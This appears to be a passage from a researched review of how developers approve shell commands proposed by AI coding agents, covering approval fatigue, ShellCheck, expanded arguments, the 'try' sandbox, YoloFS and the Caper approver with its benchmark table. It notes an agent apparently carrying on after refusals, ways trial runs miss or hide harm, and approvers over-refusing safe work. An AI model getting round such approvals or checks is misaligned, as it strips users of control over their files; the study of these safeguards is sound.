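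It is plausible that experienced developers read short, familiar commands accurately, but none of the studies tested this. Familiarity can also make developers less careful. A third of Salerno's respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but after seeing many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Someone who has approved `rm -rf build/tmp` fifty times knows what it does, but is probably also the least likely to notice the space in `rm -rf build /tmp`, which deletes both `build` and `/tmp`.

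The opposing view is that frequent prompts and dense commands make approval a weak check. The evidence about frequency is fairly good. It includes the decline during sessions in Anthropic's experiment and the remarks of two of Salerno's interviewees. One said there was no way to go through all the requests, and the other complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Many people avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about Bash commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

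A refusal may also achieve less than the developer intended. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on with the task. The interviewee thought Codex had found a way around the refusals, but couldn't tell whether it had instead found an acceptable alternative.

There is much less evidence about dense commands. The Unix experiments give some reason to think that longer pipelines strain memory more, but none of the approval studies varied command length or complexity. Anthropic's testers failed to refuse commands that were supposedly obvious, so density can't fully explain their mistakes.

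Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves, and in 2.4% of those that used the automatic check. This fits the second view, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also relies on a model's grading of the harm and excludes unflagged sessions.

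The frequency of prompts may not be the only problem, since Yan's results don't show that people who see fewer prompts decide more carefully. One group set rules in advance for which kinds of action the assistant should ask about, and saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. This group approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions it was asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every prompt. Part of the gap may be due to selection, since people who had banned a kind of action never saw a prompt for it. A session of 18 actions may also be too short for fatigue to matter much.

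Participants in Yan's study who approved every action spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds on each. At that speed, 1,000 prompts would take a little over two hours. If ten of the commands were harmful, a developer who caught them as rarely as Anthropic's testers did would stop one or two. A developer who caught nine would find the time well spent if even one of them would have wiped a home directory. Nobody has measured where experienced developers working on their own machines fall between these two rates.

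The two views differ least on high-stakes work. Anthropic recommends that people review changes to production systems themselves, even with the automatic check on. To follow that advice, a developer has to recognise which prompts could affect production, but can't tell that from a line like `make clean && make`.

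## Checks and trial runs that add to reading the text

When a developer can't tell what a shell command will do by reading it, a program can check it for known mistakes, work out its exact arguments, or run it on a protected copy of the files and list what changed. Each method adds information that the text lacks, but researchers have hardly tested these methods on people who approve commands.

Suppose that an agent wants to remove the products of an old build and proposes this command:

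`rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR/"*`

An earlier step failed to set `BUILD_DIR`, so the variable is empty. The line has the same form as Steam's and would delete almost everything that the user has permission to delete. This is roughly what the developer would see with each aid, and what they would see if the variable held the intended path, `/home/ann/app/build`:

| Aid | Variable is empty | Variable holds the intended path |
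|---|---|---|
| Linter | Use `"${var:?}"` to ensure this never expands to `/*` | The same warning |
| Exact arguments | `rm`, `-rf`, `/bin`, `/boot`, `/etc`, `/home` and so on | `rm`, `-rf`, `/home/ann/app/build/main.o` |
| Trial run | `/home (deleted)` and so on | `/home/ann/app/build/main.o (deleted)` |

The linter's warning is ShellCheck's *SC2115*, whose page uses Steam's line as its example. ShellCheck checks only the text, so it gives the same warning whether the line would clear a build folder or wipe a home directory. A developer who sees the warning every day above harmless commands will probably start to ignore it. It is more useful as a reason to send the command back to the agent. If the agent adds the `:?` guard, the developer no longer has to know whether the variable is empty.

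ShellCheck has a separate message for variables that the code never assigns, but only if the name contains a lowercase letter, so it would flag `dir` but not `BUILD_DIR`. Even for `dir`, the message would be weak evidence of a mistake at an approval prompt, because the agent may have set the variable in an earlier command that ShellCheck didn't check. Researchers have tested ShellCheck on scripts and on AI models' commands, but apparently not with people who have to approve a command.

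### The exact arguments

A list of the arguments would give the danger away at once, because `/bin` and `/home` have nothing to do with the build. Bash can print one:

`printf '%s\n' rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR/"*`

The shell expands the words just as it would for `rm`, but `printf` only prints them, one per line. The separate lines also show whether `old notes.txt` is one file or two, which the `xargs -p` prompt leaves unclear. Horowitz and Heer mention another option, `set -x`, but it makes the shell log commands as it runs them, which is too late for an approval.

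Expansion can have effects of its own, however. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, give the example of a script, `delete.sh`, that an AI model might write to clean up the directory it is in:

`rm -fr "$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"/*`

This single line reproduces the Steam bug, and starting the script with `sh delete.sh` triggers it. To show the developer the final arguments, a program would have to run the commands inside `$(...)`. That is harmless here, but with `echo "$(rm budget.txt)"` it would delete the file before the developer had decided whether to approve the command. If the program leaves the substitution unexpanded, the developer doesn't see the one argument that matters.

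An expanded display can also leak secrets. For example, `mysql -p"$DB_PASSWORD"` connects to a database using a password stored in a variable, and the expanded command would show that password on the screen and in any log of the prompts. A program could mask such values, but it would first have to recognise them, which is harder when a variable's name doesn't indicate that it holds a secret.

Some lines also can't be fully expanded before they run. In `unzip photos.zip; rm *.tmp`, the names that replace `*.tmp` depend on what `unzip` creates, so a program would have to run the first command to display the second. Seeing the expanded arguments also doesn't tell a reader what the command will do with them. For example, `find . -delete -name "*.tmp"` looks almost the same after expansion as before. We know of no test of such a display with people who approve commands.

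### How `try` records changes

Lamprou and colleagues wrote `try`, a Linux program that runs a command without letting it change the real files. It then lists the changes the command would make, and the user can accept them, refuse them, or inspect them and keep only some. For the clean-up script, run as `try sh delete.sh`, their paper shows a list that begins with `/home (deleted)` and `/etc (deleted)`, followed by the question "Apply these changes?" The list is probably an illustration rather than real output, since a command inside `try` can't operate on other users' files and `/etc` normally belongs to root.

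`try` relies on an overlay file system, which presents two directories as one. The lower layer holds the real files, and the upper layer, which starts empty, collects the changes. Suppose that a command reads `main.c`, adds a line to `notes.txt` and deletes `old.txt`:

- Linux doesn't find `main.c` in the upper layer, so the command reads the real file in the lower one.
- Linux copies `notes.txt` into the upper layer, and the command changes the copy.
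- Linux puts a marker for `old.txt`, called a whiteout, in the upper layer. The command can no longer find the file, but the real one is still there.

According to the Linux kernel documentation, recording removals in the upper layer as "whiteouts" lets `rm` work without changing the lower layer. When the command ends, the upper layer contains all the command's changes to files, and `try` lists them. If the person accepts, `try` replaces each changed file with its copy from the upper layer and deletes each file that has a whiteout. If the person refuses, `try` discards the changes.

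Lamprou and colleagues ran 25 jobs, including five scripts by ChatGPT, with and without `try`, and the resulting files were the same. The five scripts took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long with `try` as without it. The researchers did not run an experiment with users, but they describe some experiences of colleagues and students, who often refused the changes when a command had written outside the folder they expected or had changed more files than they expected, as when `chmod +x *` made every file in a directory executable. A person can notice either problem without knowing the rule behind the mistake. But these reports are informal and don't include how often someone accepted a harmful change.

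### How a trial run can mislead

A trial is useful only if `try` runs the same command the developer would otherwise have run. Like `echo` in a dry run, `try` affects only the command directly after it and not that command's redirections, so `try sort f > f` and `try cd build; rm -rf *` can both destroy real data.

binpash's *try* can also lose quotation marks. According to the project's page, `try bash -c "echo a"` runs `bash -c echo a`. Likewise, `try bash -c "rm -rf build"` would run `rm` with no file names. The list of changes would be empty, and the developer might conclude that the real command was harmless. The safest way to test an agent's command is probably to save the exact line in a script and run the script under `try`.

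Files can also change between the trial and the approval. `try` applies the recorded changes instead of running the command again, and it replaces whole files. If the trial changed `notes.txt` and Ann then edited the real file, accepting the changes would overwrite her edit. If the trial deleted a folder, accepting would also delete anything she had saved there since. Using the trial only as a preview and then running the command normally avoids applying outdated changes, but the second run may give a different result if the files have changed.

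A trial also covers only the files that exist when it is run. One of the ChatGPT scripts compresses files with `-exec sh -c 'gzip "{}"' \;`, which makes `find` insert each file's name into a command that a second shell runs. If a name contained `$(...)`, that shell would run whatever was inside the parentheses, but a trial on files with ordinary names would not reveal the problem.

A long list of changes may go unread, just like a long command. Lamprou and colleagues acknowledge that the number of effects can overwhelm a user, and they offer an add-on that uses a language model to summarize the effects, starting with the most important. The developer then relies on the model to identify which effects matter most.

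Zhong, Liao and colleagues describe a related system, YoloFS, in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). It lets an agent run commands without asking the user to approve each one, and holds back the changes until the user reviews them at the end of the session. The user is interrupted less often but has to review a whole session's changes at once instead of one command's. YoloFS still interrupts for some kinds of access. If a program hidden in a build tries to read the user's SSH key, which gives access to other machines, YoloFS blocks the attempt and shows the user which file was involved.

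None of this can undo what happens on other machines. If a developer uses `try` to test `ssh server "rm -rf $dir/*"`, the server deletes its files, because `try` leaves the network on by default, and `try` finds no local changes to list. With the network off, `ssh` fails and the developer learns nothing about the deletion. The project's documentation, *Do, or do not. There is no try*, warns people not to use `try` for commands they don't already trust, which rules out some of the commands an approver would most want to test.

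Horowitz and Heer explain that no tool can simulate network requests in general, because it can't predict how an arbitrary server would reply. Even a request that only fetches data can cost money or use up a quota. They suggest a tool could stop at each request and let the user either allow it or type in a made-up reply so that the rest of the script can run, but they haven't tested this. Print jobs and changes to other running programs raise similar problems.

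### A model that judges the recorded effects

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu and colleagues compare two projects in which an agent proposes the same `make clean && make`. A linter would flag nothing in either project, and the exact arguments would add no information to the command's text. A trial run would list the source code and the project's history among the deletions in one project, but only the `build` directory in the other. Whether a deletion is harmful also depends on the request, since another user may have asked for the same files to be deleted.

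Their system, Caper, makes a trial run of every shell command and has a language model decide in place of a person:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works, a closed-off environment with its own files and no network access.
2. It runs the command there under `strace`, a program that records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, for instance to open a file or connect to a server. The agent doesn't receive the output yet.
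3. It condenses the recording and the changes to files into a short effects report.
4. The model receives the user's request, the conversation so far, the command and the report. It answers ALLOW or BLOCK and gives a reason.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and passes on the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that it can look for a safer way.

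The recordings are mostly routine activity and have a median size of 62.5 kilobytes, compared with 0.9 kilobytes for the reports. A report covers lasting changes to files, attempts to use the network, and output. It also notes when a command reads passwords or keys but omits their values, so it avoids the risk of leaking them that comes with an expanded display.

In one task, the agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, which sounds like a check of the project's dependencies. The report showed that the script had read `.env`, a file that often contains passwords, and had tried to make outside connections. Neither action is apparent from the command itself. The model blocked the command.

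Wu and colleagues used two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, has 682 tasks in which the obvious way to do what the user asks causes harm, such as deleting data or leaking a password. They built the second, YoloFS-Ext, from 13 small projects in the YoloFS research. In each of its 102 harmful tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file the request doesn't mention. Each of these tasks has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so refusing the command in the safe version is always a mistake.

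They compared Caper with six existing systems. CARE applies fixed rules and passes doubtful cases to a model. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are models that judge whether a text is safe. The other two are Claude Code's auto mode and YoloFS, which shows the agent a summary of its changes so that the agent can undo them. The same model, GLM-5.3-Flash, acted as the agent in every row of this table, which gives percentages of tasks:

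| System | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | YoloFS-Ext tasks completed safely | Safe twins refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7 | 71.6 | 17.6 | – |
| CARE | 15.0 | 69.6 | 15.7 | 2.0 |
| TS-Guard | 18.8 | 94.1 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6 | 62.7 | 18.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0 | 67.6 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| YoloFS | 21.2 | 35.3 | 22.5 | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8 | 62.7 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
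| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0 | 6.9 | 40.2 | 2.0 |
| Caper | 6.7 | 7.8 | 60.8 | 1.0 |

Caper's 7.8% on YoloFS-Ext represents only eight tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.0 to 14.7%. But the interval for auto mode starts at 53.1%, so chance can't explain the gap. More harm occurred with TS-Guard than with no approval at all. TS-Guard refused 38.9% of all commands but stopped the harmful one in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks, so it may often have kept the agent from inspecting a tool before running it.

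### Reading the code compared with running it

The systems that judge text tended to treat a dangerous command and its safe twin alike, as expected when the two commands are identical. Caper's own model had the same difficulty without the effects report, letting harm through in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and refusing 61.8% of the safe twins. When it received only the command, it refused every harmless `./run.sh` and `./tool` but hardly any harmless `make go`, apparently because it was judging by how familiar the command looked.

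Wu and colleagues also compared reading directly with a trial run, though a model did the reading. The model read the command and the scripts that the command calls, up to three levels deep, and predicted the effects. When the approver saw these predictions instead of the recorded effects, harm fell to 3.9%, slightly below Caper's own rate, but the approver was still too unsure to allow 61.8% of the harmless twins.

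Caper's report shows the altered lines in small text files, which makes it more useful than a bare list of changed files. Without those lines, the number of harmful overwrites rose from three to ten, because the report showed only that an overwritten file's size had changed. The list from `try` has the same weakness. It marks such a file as "modified", and the person has to open it to see that the contents are gone.

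The 1.0% refusal rate for safe twins probably understates how often Caper interferes with safe work, because it includes only refusals of the command that runs the tool. Caper refused at least one command in 107 of the 204 YoloFS-Ext tasks. Only 102 of the 204 were dangerous, so it refused a command in at least five of the safe twins. On SABER, it refused at least one command in 78.8% of tasks, and the share of tasks completed without harm fell from 57.4% with no approval to 48.6% with Caper. SABER has no safe twins, so we can't tell how many of those refusals were mistakes.

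YoloFS-Ext also suits Caper, because Wu and colleagues built it around harm that the command's text doesn't show. They scored YoloFS on the files as the agent left them for review, when a person could still have rejected the changes, and they didn't include the questions that YoloFS asks about access to files. Its 35.3% is therefore the harm left for a person to find, and nobody has measured how much a person would find.

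Caper is fairly fast and inexpensive. The model takes a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, about the same as without the report, and the container adds about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. Model use cost about 1.9 cents per SABER task, compared with 0.6 cents for the agent alone.

Caper has some of the same limits as `try`. It keeps the network off so that nothing can leave the container before the decision, but a command that needs a server then can't complete normally. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing approved services such as package registries, or sending requests to a stand-in that returns placeholder replies. A malicious tool could also detect the trial and do nothing harmful until later, and neither set of tasks includes such a tool.

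No person approved or refused anything in these tests. Developers would probably find an effects report easier to judge than `make clean && make`, but an approver can still make a bad decision with good evidence. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker model as the approver, the report cut refusals of safe twins from 53.9% to 4.9%. Harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%, though that rise could be due to chance. They recommend adding human review to Caper for high-stakes actions, but they haven't tested how well reviewers would judge its reports.
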